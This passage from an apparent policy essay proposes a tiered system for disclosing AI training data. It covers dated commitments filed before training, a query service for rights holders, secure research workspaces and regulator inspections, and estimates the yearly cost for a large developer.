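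A commitment filed before training would partly fill the gap, because someone else would hold a dated record of it. This record would resemble the time stamps in Alfaro's example. The ratings aroused suspicion because a device had recorded when the doctor entered them, and a later explanation could not change the recorded time.

### A design with several levels of access

An AI disclosure scheme could follow the medical system in giving different readers different access, but it would need to change some of the rules. YODA's agreement bars researchers from using patients' data in lawsuits. Applying that rule to everyone would shut out authors, who want to know whether their books were used so that they can ask for payment or sue. Rights holders need a separate service that answers narrow questions, while researchers who see the data itself can accept a ban on using it in lawsuits.

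An independent body should run both. Developers would fund it through a fee but have no say in individual decisions, much as Johnson & Johnson pays for YODA while Yale decides on data requests. Vivli lets the company refuse requests, which would be a poor model here because the developers with the most to hide would refuse most often.

The query service should report how much of a work it finds, because a famous sentence from a novel may be in the corpus only through reviews that quote it. An answer such as "96% of this book's passages" is far more useful than "yes". The service would ask for some evidence that the person owns the work and limit the number of queries. Otherwise, a competitor could reconstruct a developer's list of sources by asking about millions of pages.

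Inspection would be the last level. McKernon and colleagues point out that the US programme for dangerous pathogens already inspects laboratories to confirm what they disclose, and runs background checks on key staff. AI inspectors could take a random sample of the training data, search the data for specific material, read the code that filters it, and rerun parts of the training. Like the FDA, they could choose developers partly by risk, but they should pick some at random so that no developer can count on avoiding inspection.

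The next table gives rough costs for one large developer with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The estimates are based on $200,000 a year per employee, one large model trained each year for $100 million, and ten research projects that each use a workspace at Vivli's top rate of $280 a day. Search indexes for open corpora take up about seven bytes a token, so an index of this corpus would need 70 terabytes, which would cost about $84,000 a year at $100 per terabyte per month.

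| Level | Who has access | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Already required |
| Confidential file and commitment | The regulator | $0.2 million (one engineer) |
| Query service | Rights holders and data subjects | $0.7 million (the index and three staff) |
| Secure workspace | Approved researchers and auditors | $1.6 million (ten projects and three staff) |
| Inspection | The regulator's inspectors | $0.5 million (two or three staff) |
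| Rerunning 1% of training | The regulator's inspectors | $1 million |

The total is about $4 million a year. The true cost could easily be two or three times that, since security for a corpus this valuable would be expensive and the first few inspections would go slowly. Even $12 million would be only 0.024% of turnover for a company with $50 billion in annual sales.

The same system would ruin a company with turnover of $20 million. Smaller developers could share one query service and face only occasional inspections. Those that publish their corpus could skip every level except the summary and the commitment. This exemption would also give open developers a small advantage in return for disclosure that their larger competitors avoid.

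If a legislature can add only one requirement to the public summary, it should choose the commitment. A regulator can set up a query service or hire inspectors years later, but it cannot obtain a dated fingerprint of data that a developer has since changed or deleted.
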